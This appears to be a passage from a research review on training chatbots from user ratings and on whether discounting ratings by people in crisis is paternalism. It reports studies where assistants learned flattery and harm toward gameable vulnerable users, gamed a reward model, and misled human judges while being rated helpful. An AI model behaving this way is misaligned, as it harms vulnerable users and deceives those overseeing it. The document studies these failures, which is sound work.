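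| Weight of the heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase is a rise from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million prompts. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Safety reward model scores also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained for hearts.

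Training for hearts made the assistant more cheerful. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes repeated "bye" turn after turn, because people often leave a heart on a friendly farewell. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one published comparison, a user says they are unhappy. Both assistants offer sympathy, but the original asks what is on the user's mind, while the one trained for hearts lists resources. The reward model gave the reply with the resources a higher score.

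Two other findings are relevant to vulnerable users. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because people rarely put a heart on a refusal, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users are likely to be emotionally involved. But the researchers grouped conversations by purpose, not by the user's mental state, and the extra hearts could reflect better support, flattery or a warmer tone.

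A newer project at Meta used ratings more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' choices. The researchers also used predictions of whether users would press thumbs-up or keep talking to help select example replies for the model to imitate. They considered these signals noisy and their use in reinforcement learning an unsolved problem.

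Seven of the eight versions that Nie and colleagues released to the public made people use the characters more. The exception was the twelfth version, whose replies the reward model scored higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on real users' conversations, even though use per active user fell by 2.9%. It had learned to get high scores without becoming more engaging. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% in these comparisons as a warning sign. This protects their measure of engagement, but a version that kept a lonely or deluded person talking for longer would still count as an improvement.

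### How much simulated users and small models can show

In the experiments with simulated users, the researchers told one model to rate like a person who wants encouragement, and another model learned from those ratings to encourage. This invites the objection that they built in the result, and the experiments can't show how many people would give such ratings. They do show what training on them can do, which was uncertain beforehand because the models' earlier safety training might have prevented it. Williams and colleagues reply that even a small minority of such users is enough to produce the effect, and that such a minority plausibly exists.

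Some evidence from real people supports that assumption. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose a worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. Williams and colleagues point to a study in which a model trained on human feedback learned to mislead its human judges about factual and coding questions. They argue that users should be easier to mislead than hired annotators, because users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, while the model normally knows nothing about an annotator. Neither study involved people selected for being in a vulnerable state.

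Simulated users can also be wrong about what people like. Eshuijs and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, predict the ratings for a sample of replies, and it came within one point of Llama's rating on the ten-point scale only about 12% of the time. The two models agreed much more about whether a reply was harmful, coming within one point in 82% of cases. Llama's simulated therapy users also rewarded replies that asked questions, whereas training the assistant at Meta to earn hearts from real users made it ask fewer. The settings and instructions differed, so these two results don't directly contradict each other, but the mismatch is a reason to distrust any detailed prediction about which replies a person in crisis would reward.

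Real ratings are also much scarcer. The simulated users rated every reply, while Meta's users left a heart on about one reply in 1,000. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If both rates held, a billion messages would produce only about 100 hearts in such conversations. A company could still collect that many, but the assistant might learn the pattern slowly or not at all, especially if other training signals opposed it.

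The experiments' conversations were also very short, with one reply in the therapy setting, so they can't represent the woman who asks about cancer every night. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was so unstable that the assistant didn't become noticeably more harmful than it had with one or two steps.

The models in the simulations had at most 27 billion parameters, and leading assistants are now far more capable. The hearts experiment and the GPT-4o update show that users' approval can change larger models too, but not that those models would single out vulnerable users. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to the largest models, and their correlations rest on only 11 models. A developer couldn't tell from a model's behavior before training whether it would learn to single out these users. In the therapy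 setting, three models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters treated gameable and other users alike before training. Afterward, the 7 and 14 billion parameter models were still relatively safe, but the 4 billion parameter model was more harmful than models a fraction of its size.

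## Whether discounting a rating is paternalism

A developer who wants to avoid the harm these experiments produced could give some ratings less weight in training, or none. But that means deciding that what people in crisis said they liked is a poor guide to what is good for them. Critics could call this paternalism, which roughly means acting against or without people's wishes for their own good. How serious the charge is depends partly on whether a rating is just weak evidence or is more like a vote or a refusal of treatment, which would be worse to ignore.

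### Evidence, votes and personal choices

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that developers can give hired annotators. Annotators can stand in for the designers, who may overrule them in any disagreement. They can supply evidence, for example about whether a claim is true or whether most people would find a joke offensive. Or they can have authority, in which case their judgement gives the designers a reason to change the model even if the designers think that judgement is mistaken. Developers seldom say which role they intend. The OpenAI designers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were an exception. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned down annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

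Users don't rate replies on the designers' behalf, because nobody tells them what the designers want. But they rate replies to their own problems, so a user's rating, unlike an annotator's, might also be a choice about their own life.

If a rating is evidence, a thumbs-up should improve a developer's opinion of a reply only if the rater approves of good replies more often than bad ones. By Bayes' rule,

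odds of a good reply after a thumbs-up = odds before × P(thumbs-up | good) / P(thumbs-up | bad)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply is as likely to be good as bad. If a rater approves of 80% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, a thumbs-up raises the odds that the reply is good to two to one. If the man who fears his neighbours approves of 60% of each, his thumbs-up gives no information about quality and should get zero weight. If he approves of 40% of good replies and 80% of bad ones, his thumbs-up halves the odds that the reply is good, so it should count against the reply. A developer who makes this correction accurately isn't being paternalistic, just as a doctor isn't when she ignores a temperature taken right after a hot drink. But it is difficult to make the correction accurately because nobody has measured these percentages.

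His ratings may still be good evidence about other things, such as whether a reply sounded cold. Coyne recommends that developers collect separate judgements about different qualities, which a single thumbs button doesn't allow.

Discounting a rating is more serious if the rating is a vote. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) compares ratings to votes because in both cases people's preferences settle something for everyone. An election official can't throw out a ballot because the voter believes something false, since that would deny the voter an equal say. But Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has this kind of authority. He suggests that a group could have it if its members were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed to be bound by them. Users who happen to press a rating button aren't such a sample, and developers have said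 only that they may use the ratings.

The usual training method would also be a strange way to count votes. It resembles the Borda count, which can go against a majority, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains. Suppose 100 people rank three replies to the man: one confirms the plot, one acknowledges his fear and one only refers him to a doctor. Of these people, 51 rank the replies in that order, and the other 49 put acknowledgement first, referral second and confirmation last. Confirmation beats each of the other replies by 51 to 49. But its average chance of being preferred is only 51%, while acknowledgement's is 74.5% (49% against confirmation and 100% against referral). If raters compare all the pairs equally often, the reward model will score acknowledgement highest. Anyone who objects to discounting ratings because they are votes should object to this result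 too.

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) shows what it means for a choice about one's own life to be binding. Bob needs a feeding tube after a stroke, understands the risks and benefits, and refuses it. His doctor must comply, even if she thinks the tube would be good for him. Carl needs the same tube, but he is confused, doesn't grasp the risks, and believes in a conspiracy involving his doctor. His refusal doesn't settle the matter, but it still counts, because forcing the tube on him could do more harm than good and having some control over his life may be good for him.

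Groll points out that a demand can bind others even if obeying it does no good, whereas a factual claim is a reason to believe something only to the extent that it is likely to be true. A thumbs-up is hardly a demand, because the user gives it after the reply and it affects only a later model. A message telling the assistant to stop recommending hotlines would be closer to Bob's refusal. Carl's case suggests that the man's thumbs-down should count for something even when the reply was accurate, because a reply he hates may drive him away.

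### Rival definitions of paternalism

According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone acts paternalistically towards another person if they interfere with that person's liberty or autonomy, do so without that person's consent, and do so only because they believe it will benefit that person.

Discounting a rating probably meets the consent condition, because nobody asks the user. But it may not interfere with liberty or autonomy. Dworkin's clear cases of interference include physical force, lying, and withholding information that the person has a right to. If a company ignores the man's thumbs-up, he can still read the reply, believe it and act on it. Dworkin describes a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to another, to spend on the first child's behalf. Dworkin sees no interference with liberty, because the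 first child had no legal claim to the money. Users likewise have no obvious claim to decide how a company trains its model. A company would come closer to interference if it promised to act on every rating and then secretly discarded some.

The condition about motive may also fail, because developers might discount a rating partly to protect other users or to avoid lawsuits, and not only for the rater's own good. Dworkin himself asks whether "only" is too strict.

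The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's definition of paternalism doesn't require any loss of liberty. *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox, 2019) illustrates why with an example of two brothers. Angus is trying to give up smoking, and every morning Malcolm buys up Angus's favourite cigarettes in all the local shops so that he won't be tempted. Malcolm violates no right, and may even help Angus do what he most wants, but he treats his brother like a child. On Shiffrin's definition, people act paternalistically if they substitute their own judgement or agency for someone else's because they consider their own superior. The substitution must concern the other person's interests or matters properly under that person's control, and it must be meant to affect the person or those matters. A developer who replaces the man's opinion of what helps him with a clinician's opinion seems to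 meet this definition, if the developer aims to affect him and not only other users.

According to *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018), Shiffrin holds that only competent adults can be treated paternalistically. If the man can't judge replies about his neighbours, discounting his ratings of those replies isn't paternalism in her sense. But if a filter also discards the ratings of a woman whose neighbours really are spying on her, the developer may be treating her paternalistically.

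The philosopher Jonathan Quong defines paternalism as trying to benefit someone because you doubt their ability to make the right decision or manage the situation, even if they had the relevant information. A developer fits this definition if it discounts the man's rating for his sake because it thinks he can't tell a good reply from a bad one, but not if it only wants to improve replies to other people.

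Fox objects that people can meet Shiffrin's and Quong's definitions of paternalism without caring about the other person. He imagines a woman at a lecture who interrupts a muddled questioner to put the question better, only because she wants to hear the answer. That may be insulting, but Fox doesn't think it is paternalistic, because paternalists act out of concern for the person. He also thinks this concern partly excuses them when they turn out to be wrong. On his account, a company that ignores ratings only to avoid lawsuits isn't paternalistic, but it also lacks that partial excuse.

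Groll's 2012 definition is much broader. It covers anyone who acts for another person's good without treating that person's will as settling the matter. Even a developer that trained on every thumbs-up would be paternalistic if it did so because it had concluded that this was good for users. But Groll doesn't think all paternalism is wrong. For example, the person who makes decisions for Carl acts paternalistically but does nothing wrong.

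A company might answer that it owns the model and can train it as it likes. Groll's 2018 chapter considers a similar defence. Rob hides his own car keys so that his friend Fatima, who is losing her hearing at loud concerts, can't drive to another one. She has no right to his car, but Groll argues that Rob still wrongs her, because competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely for their own good. In Groll's earlier paper, a company owner called Eleanor bans trans fats from the staff cafeteria for her employees' benefit, even though they all voted against the ban in a survey. Groll expects many people to find this unjustified. But the ban wouldn't have been paternalistic if she had imposed it to save money or to avoid taking part in selling unhealthy food.

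On this view, a company that refuses to help with suicide plans is acting paternalistically if it refuses solely for the user's good, but not if it refuses because it doesn't want to take part in them. A paternalistic refusal may still be justified.

### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, nobody can warn the man because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him, while a hard paternalist would sometimes still stop him.

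The philosopher Joel Feinberg took the soft view. He held that people may intervene when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, by giving them information or pointing out a flaw in their reasoning, but must respect any voluntary choice the person then makes. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, similarly defines soft paternalism by whether the person's choice was "substantially voluntary".

If there is no plot, the man who rewards a reply confirming one resembles the man at the bridge, because he doesn't know the reply is false. But a translator could warn the man at the bridge, whereas a delusion persists despite contrary evidence. Giving the deluded man the facts may never lead to the informed choice that a soft paternalist is waiting for. The soft paternalist would have to argue that the delusion itself makes the man's preference less than voluntary. That argument would justify discounting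 his ratings of replies about the plot while he holds the delusion, but not his ratings of replies about his router.

The woman who fears cancer already has the facts, so ignorance can't justify discounting her thumbs-up. A soft paternalist could argue that her compulsion makes both her requests for reassurance and her approval less voluntary. Dworkin also describes weak paternalism, which allows interference only with choices that defeat a person's own ends. She wants to stop being afraid, and if nightly reassurance keeps the fear going, discounting her thumbs-up serves that end.

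Dworkin's article argues that since we all know we can become depressed, we would agree in advance to brief interventions to find out whether depression is behind a wish to die and to try to treat it. This supports setting aside a user's thumbs-up for help with a suicide plan, particularly since suicidal intent often fades within hours. The argument is less persuasive for someone who has wanted to die for years and would give the same rating on a calm day. In that case, a developer could appeal to hard paternalism or to the danger that the same reply would pose to someone in a brief crisis.

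### Harm to other people

Discounting a rating to protect other people from harm isn't paternalism towards the rater. In the passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Paternalism* (2012), Mill allows society to use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. A motorcyclist who refuses a helmet mainly endangers himself, but a user's rating changes a model that many people use. In the worked example, state-driven ratings made the model far more likely to confirm the plot in every later conversation of that kind, most of which would involve people other than the raters.

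This argument is weaker if the strangers would also welcome the harmful reply. Dworkin calls a ban on making cigarettes impure paternalism. The ban restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers who know the risks and consent to them, so it overrides the smokers' wishes for their own good. Similarly, a developer that discounts the man's rating to protect other people who believe in plots is treating those people paternalistically if they also want confirmation.

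The argument for discounting a rating is stronger when the rating affects people who don't want what the rater wants. In the experiments with simulated users, the assistant sometimes behaved harmfully even towards users who didn't reward harm. If the assistant confirms a user's suspicions about their neighbours and the user acts on them, the neighbours could suffer, and they haven't agreed to anything either.

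Personalisation weakens the argument further. Suppose people have 1,000 conversations about plots each month, and the man has ten of them. His ratings can affect the other 990 if everyone uses the same model, but only his own ten if they train only his assistant. The neighbours would still be at risk, but nearly everything a person does has some effect on others, as Groll's 2018 chapter notes, so the developer would have to show a likely and serious harm. The woman's nightly questions affect hardly anyone else. If her ratings trained only her own assistant, a developer would need some other reason to discount them, most obviously her own good.

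Harm to other users also doesn't explain how the assistant should treat the man who gave the rating. He will talk to it again tomorrow, and what it tells him then needs its own justification. Cholbi (2016) notes that Mill rules out compulsion but allows people to reason with others, persuade them and plead with them. An assistant that plainly tells the man it has no evidence of a plot is reasoning with him. It is harder to defend repeatedly changing the subject to distract him without saying so.

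Developers can address this in their written specifications. A sample specification in *SIGMA* (2026) tells a model to treat users as intelligent adults, explain risks they may have missed and then respect their choices. It also says that avoiding paternalism doesn't mean helping with genuinely harmful conduct. An assistant could follow these instructions without agreeing that there is a plot, but it would probably break them if it lectured the woman about her anxiety every time she mentioned a headache. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks, without answering, when an AI may resist people's stated wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing.

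### Older arguments about mistaken preferences

Economists and philosophers faced a similar problem long before chatbots, when they asked whether utilitarians who want to satisfy people's preferences should count every preference. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they should count a person's "true" preferences, the ones the person would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism or envy.

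Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that if only the amount of satisfaction matters, feeding a starving person can't be distinguished from indulging the same person's sadism. Laundering means filtering out objectionable preferences before adding up the rest. Chang (2000) also discusses laundering antisocial preferences in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. But a man who wants someone to believe him about his neighbours isn't malicious, so Harsanyi's argument about mistaken preferences fits his rating better. On that argument, a developer should ask which reply the man would prefer if he knew whether the plot was real.

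Nobody can observe that preference, so the developer has to infer it. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying on people's actual choices, except when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. In their example, American visitors to Britain step in front of traffic because they look the wrong way, and no one would conclude that they want to be hit.

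Bernheim and Rangel require evidence of a fault in how a person chose before discounting the choice; an observer's dislike of it isn't enough. Suppose that at three in the morning a woman prefers a reply that encourages suicide, and at noon she prefers one that discourages it. Without a reason to trust one choice over the other, their approach doesn't rank the two replies. Evidence that she was in an acute crisis at night could be a reason to trust the noon choice. But if a developer infers the crisis from her preference for the harmful reply, it has assumed what it needed to show.

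In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise treating departures from rational choice as mistakes and then reconstructing what people would have chosen without them. They argue that this assumes each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which psychology distorts. The objection is serious when a man never gives up his delusion, because the developer has to imagine a version of him who doesn't hold it. It is less serious when someone recovers from a crisis, because that person can say what they now think of the reply.

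In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) also propose judging an assistant's conduct from the person's later point of view. They would rule out a course of interaction if the person's dissatisfaction with it, judged by the preferences they hold at the end, exceeded a set limit. This rule would exclude helping with a suicide plan if the person survived and regretted it. On its own, the rule could miss an assistant that strengthened a user's delusion, because the user might end up more grateful than before. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want users' changing preferences to rest on sound beliefs and be protected from manipulation.

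### Injustice to people as knowers

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives someone too little credibility because of prejudice. The psychiatrist Paul Crichton and the philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd have argued that psychiatric patients are especially vulnerable to this, because others readily dismiss what they say as a symptom. Suppose a woman with schizophrenia gives a thumbs-down to a message referring her to a hotline because the hotline was closed. If a developer discards her rating because of her diagnosis, the developer treats her unjustly and loses a useful fact.

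Coyne argues that people in a situation can often see how a decision will harm them when outsiders can't, so leaving them out is unfair and also makes the evidence worse.

A developer could reply that giving a rating less weight isn't always prejudice. A wine taster with a heavy cold shouldn't judge a competition that day, and saying so is no insult. Similarly, a developer can conclude from good evidence that a person can't assess one kind of reply at a particular time without treating that person as inferior. This defence requires evidence about the particular rating, so it covers discounting a rating that depends on a delusion, but not discounting everything a person with a diagnosis says.

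Developers often lack that evidence. If a developer ignored the ratings of everyone flagged in the earlier detector example, most of those people would not be in the state that was supposed to justify ignoring them. Some of those who were in that state might still have sound complaints. A fair judgement would also consider the person's reasons, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't give.

### Companies' interest in unwelcome feedback

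A company that can dismiss feedback as unsound may do so when the feedback is merely inconvenient. A scripted refusal may protect the company from lawsuits, and a user who gives a thumbs-up to a long, affectionate conversation is a loyal customer. The company could therefore attribute a thumbs-down on the refusal to distress but count the thumbs-up, even if both came from the same person on the same night.

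Coyne warns of what he calls responsibility laundering. A company may claim to defer to annotators, because they are experts or represent the public, while keeping most of the control. Responsibility for harmful replies then seems to shift away from the company. A company that discounts some users' ratings could do something similar by saying that its assistant reflects what people want, even though the company chose whose wants to leave out.

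The company can best answer this objection by limiting its own discretion. It could publish its rule for discounting before seeing the ratings, and apply the same rule to praise and complaints. If it discounted 40% of complaints from conversations that showed signs of crisis but only 5% of the praise, it would have to explain the difference. Dworkin's article quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that officials should disclose what they are doing when they arrange people's choices to influence them. The same requirement seems reasonable for a company whose assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people.

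A developer may also have a commercial reason to accept a deluded user's praise at face value, since people tend to return to agreeable assistants. Distrust of companies' motives is therefore a reason to check how they treat ratings, but it doesn't make following every rating preferable.

### Following ratings as a choice made for users

The objections so far seem to assume that a developer who follows ratings leaves the decision to users. Kanwal and Tran argue that no design is neutral in this way. People's immediate wants, practical goals and longer-term values can conflict, and what they say they prefer depends on how someone asks. A button that appears seconds after a reply mostly records how the reply felt. If the assistant asked the woman a week later whether their conversations had helped her worry less, she might give a different answer. A developer that trains on the button alone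 has chosen to give her immediate relief more weight than her wish to be less afraid, though she never made that choice.

The assistant's earlier replies may also have influenced the man's ratings. Kanwal and Tran point out that a system aimed only at satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish respecting what people want from shaping it.

This undermines the claim that following ratings is automatically more respectful, but it doesn't justify any particular alternative. Supporters of nudging, which means arranging choices so that people tend to pick what is good for them, similarly argue that a cafeteria manager can't avoid influencing what people eat, because the food has to go somewhere. Dworkin asks whether it still matters for people's autonomy if the manager arranges the food deliberately instead of at random. Developers can't avoid the comparison by choosing at random, since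 they have to give each kind of rating some weight, even if that weight is zero. A developer that counts every thumbs-up equally therefore has to defend that decision too.

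## When a rating should count less, and when it should be overruled

Doctors and courts have standards for deciding when to accept what a person in a mental health crisis wants. These standards deal with decisions such as whether to have an operation, but developers can borrow from them when deciding whether to discount or overrule a rating. Overruling a rating, which means training the assistant toward a reply that the rating opposes, needs a stronger justification than discounting it.

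### The four abilities behind a decision

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso and colleagues (2020), in *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients*, trace the usual standard to the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. It consists of four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's own situation and the likely consequences, reasoning with the information, and communicating a choice.

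Clinicians can score these abilities in a structured interview. *The MacCAT-T* (1997) reports a trial of one such interview with 40 patients recently hospitalized with schizophrenia or a related disorder, and 40 similar people without mental illness. The patients did worse on average at understanding and reasoning, but many did as well as the comparison group.

Calcedo-Barba and colleagues summarise 11 earlier reviews. One found that 48% of people with schizophrenia had decision-making capacity, with a range of 26% to 67%. Another found incapacity in 45% of psychiatric patients and 34% of other medical patients, though the difference could be due to chance. Most of this evidence comes from hospitals, so it may understate the abilities of people using a chatbot at home. Patients' impairments were temporary and often lessened when they were given simpler explanations. A developer who ignored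 ratings from everyone with a diagnosis would therefore discard many sound judgements.

Of the four abilities, appreciation is the most likely to fail in the man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him. He can understand a reply explaining that routers often flicker, compare it with another reply and choose between them, but he may be unable to accept that the explanation applies to his own router. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes a similar gap in some depressed patients, who could restate the medical facts but not apply them to their own lives.

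Assessors can most easily mistake disagreement for incapacity when they judge appreciation. According to *Assessment of decisional capacity*, some interviews test whether patients acknowledge their illness, while others test whether they can foresee the consequences of a decision. A few also consider distrust of medical staff, which a patient may have good reason to feel. In *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, Swedish psychiatrists included "making a medically sound decision" in their accounts of capacity, although they recognised that people with serious disorders can have capacity.

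The woman who asks about cancer every night probably has all four abilities. She understands the doctor's findings and knows that her fear is excessive, yet her thumbs-up may still be a poor guide to what helps her. A developer can discount a rating without finding that the user lacks capacity, because capacity determines who should make a decision, not whether a rating is good evidence about a reply.

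### Why an unwise choice is not enough

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that people have capacity until someone establishes otherwise. It forbids treating a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision", or before taking all practicable steps to help them decide. Someone lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one, makes them unable to decide the matter in question. To find that someone lacks capacity, an assessor must judge it more likely than not, and can't infer it merely from a condition or behaviour that invites unjustified assumptions.

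Like Bernheim and Rangel's approach, the Act therefore supports looking for evidence, other than the preference itself, that a person is in a vulnerable state. Even with that evidence, a developer needs a reason to think that the state explains the particular rating.

When someone does lack capacity, the Act requires others to act in the person's best interests. They must consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity. A doctor often can't wait for the person to regain capacity, but a developer usually can, because leaving a rating unused for a few months causes no immediate harm. The assistant's reply to the person is more urgent, but a rating given afterwards won't change it.

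Anyone who restrains a person under the Act must reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. Ignoring a thumbs-up is far milder than restraint, but the same reasoning supports requiring more evidence to overrule a rating than to discount it.

### The UN committee's objection

In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the UN disability convention, rejects the use of capacity tests to take decisions away from people. It distinguishes mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, the right to hold rights and act on them, and says that lacking the first never justifies denying the second. It objects that assessors apply tests of understanding and reasoning in a discriminatory way, and that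 the tests rest on the assumption that the inner workings of the mind can be measured accurately.

The committee wants countries to replace substituted decisions, which others make for a person, with supported ones, which the person makes with help. That help might be a trusted friend, a peer or a clearer explanation. If significant efforts fail to establish what the person wants, others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of their own view of the person's best interests. The committee says people's autonomy deserves respect "at all times, including in crisis situations".

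The committee has since widened its definition of substituted decisions. The original text joined three features with "and", but a 2018 correction joined them with "or", so a decision based on someone's objective best interests now counts as substituted even without the other two features. A collection of the committee's recommendations by the International Disability Alliance (2025) shows that the committee still tells countries to abolish the practice. Governments and legal scholars dispute whether the convention requires this.

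Discounting a thumbs-up doesn't take away anyone's legal capacity, so the committee's rule doesn't directly forbid it. But the committee's doubts about reading minds apply strongly to developers, who have only text to go on. Under its standard, developers would also ask what the man hoped to get by pressing the button. He may have wanted someone to tell him there was a plot, or to take his fear seriously, and the click is consistent with either. Skowron, a legal scholar, notes that the committee has given little guidance on finding the best interpretation, and argues that "best" doesn't simply mean "true". A developer who chooses between these readings is therefore making a judgement and needs to justify it.

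The committee also accepts that people need protection from undue influence, which it associates with fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation by a person who supports them. An assistant that told the man in thirty replies that the plot was real, without evidence, has influenced him, even if nobody intended it. Someone who rejects capacity tests could discount his rating for this reason, without claiming that anything is wrong with his mind. The committee adds that this protection must respect people's right to take risks and make mistakes.

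### Plans that people make in advance

In an advance directive, a person states how others should treat them if they later can't decide or express their wishes. In a self-binding plan, the person goes further and asks others to disregard what he or she says during a future crisis. People sometimes call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas.

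Under the Mental Capacity Act, anyone judging a person's best interests must consider relevant written statements the person made while they had capacity. The UN committee also supports advance planning, but says the person, not an assessor of capacity, should decide when an advance directive starts and stops applying.

The woman could write a plan that meets the committee's condition. She might ask the assistant in advance not to go over the evidence again once she has asked about the same symptom twice in a day, even if she complains. The plan would take effect after a fixed number of questions, so nobody would have to assess her state of mind. If she then gave a thumbs-down to a reply that followed the plan, the developer would have her own instruction as a reason not to train against that reply.

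Suppose she tells the assistant at midnight that she has changed her mind. Holding her to the plan assumes that what she wanted in the afternoon should count for more than what she wants now, which fits poorly with respecting her decisions during a crisis. The symptom may also have changed in a way that needs a doctor. A reasonable plan would therefore make an exception for new symptoms and let her cancel the plan, perhaps with a day's delay.

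Her plan covers only how the assistant treats her. She can't consent for other anxious users, although her plan is good evidence of how at least one person regards her own ratings when she is calmer. Many people will have no plan, especially those in a first episode of psychosis, who had no earlier episode to learn from.

### How many patients later agree with involuntary treatment

Psychiatrists sometimes defend involuntary treatment by predicting that the patient will later be grateful. *Coercion in psychiatric care* calls this the "Thank you" test. It cites a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients, depending on the study, later considered their involuntary admission justified or their treatment beneficial.

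*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) analysed data on 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries. Three months after the patients were admitted, interviewers asked them to rate the admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). Of the 1,353 who answered, 62.6% gave a score above 5. That share was 57.7% among patients whom staff had medicated by force and 64.6% among the rest.

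A third of the answers were missing. The approval rate for the whole group would be about 42% if all the missing patients disapproved and about 75% if they all approved. The sample was also selective, since only about half of the patients at each centre were eligible and only about 48% of those agreed to take part. People who deeply resented their detention may have been less willing to talk to researchers.

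Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third said they were pleased about it.

Later approval also doesn't show that a patient changed their mind, because they may have agreed from the start. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* found that nearly a third of involuntary patients in Norway wanted to be in hospital when researchers asked them after admission. It also cites an English study in which 40% of those interviewed after a year thought their admission was justified. In a smaller group of 59 patients from that study, 25.4% had felt on admission that hospital was necessary. If those 59 were typical and everyone who agreed at the start still agreed a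 year later, then about 75 of every 100 patients first objected, and only about 15 of those 75, or one in five, changed their minds. The share would be higher if some patients who first agreed had turned against the admission.

These patients were also judging the whole experience of detention, so a man could stop believing in a plot and still resent how staff treated him. Nobody has measured whether ratings of chatbot replies reverse more or less often than opinions of a hospital stay. But the hospital studies show that a developer can't assume a particular person will later be grateful.

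### Five questions about a rating

Together, these standards suggest five questions:

1. Does the rating concern the reply's tone or its substance? A person with a delusion can still tell when a reply sounds cold.
2. Is there evidence, apart from disagreement with the rating, that a vulnerable state explains it? Examples include several nights without sleep, an abrupt change from the person's usual thinking, or the same question asked forty times.
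3. Would the person probably reverse the rating once the state had passed? The Australian Law Reform Commission distinguishes what a person would have wanted from what is objectively in their best interests, and this question is about the first.
4. How serious is the harm from following the rating, and could anyone undo it?
5. Could another reply satisfy both what the person wants now and what they would probably want later?

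A developer should disregard a rating of a reply's substance if the user's vulnerable state more likely than not explains the rating. The user doesn't have to lack capacity, and the harm doesn't have to be severe, because a developer who wrongly disregards a rating mostly just loses one piece of evidence. If the evidence of a vulnerable state's influence is weaker, the developer can give the rating less weight instead.

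Overruling a rating requires more than counting it less. The harm should be serious and hard to undo, and there should be no acceptable reply that satisfies both wishes. The developer also needs a separate reason to think the reply the user rated lower is better, since a worthless rating is no evidence of which reply is good. If the developer is acting for the user's sake, it should also have reason to expect the user would reverse the rating.

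The worked example shows why discounting ratings and overruling them can have different results. Ignoring the state-driven ratings cut confirmation of the plot from 50% to 2%, because only 30% of the other raters chose it. If 60% had chosen it, discounting alone would have left the assistant confirming the plot 20% of the time. To make confirmation rarer than it was before training, the developer would also have to overrule the majority.

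The seriousness of the harm affects how certain a developer needs to be. Let p be the chance that a rating is state-driven, H the harm from following it if it is, and C the cost of wrongly overruling a sound rating. Overruling does less expected harm than following the rating when

p > C / (C + H)

If following a misleading rating would be as harmful as overruling a sound one, overruling is justified only when the probability that the rating is misleading exceeds 50%. If following a misleading rating would be nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it would be 99 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1%.

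Used alone, this formula would let a developer overrule almost anyone who made a dangerous choice. The rule about unwise decisions prevents that. However serious the harm, the developer still needs evidence that the user was in a vulnerable state, or a reason that doesn't depend on the user's state, such as danger to other people.

### A plot, a symptom and a plan

When the man gives a thumbs-up to a reply that confirms the plot, he is rating what the reply says. His suspicion alone doesn't show that he has a delusion, because neighbours do sometimes spy. The evidence would be stronger if he hadn't slept for four days and now read every passing car as a signal. In that case the developer should discount the rating, even though it can't be confident that he would later change his mind. Delusions can last for months, and some patients never change their view.

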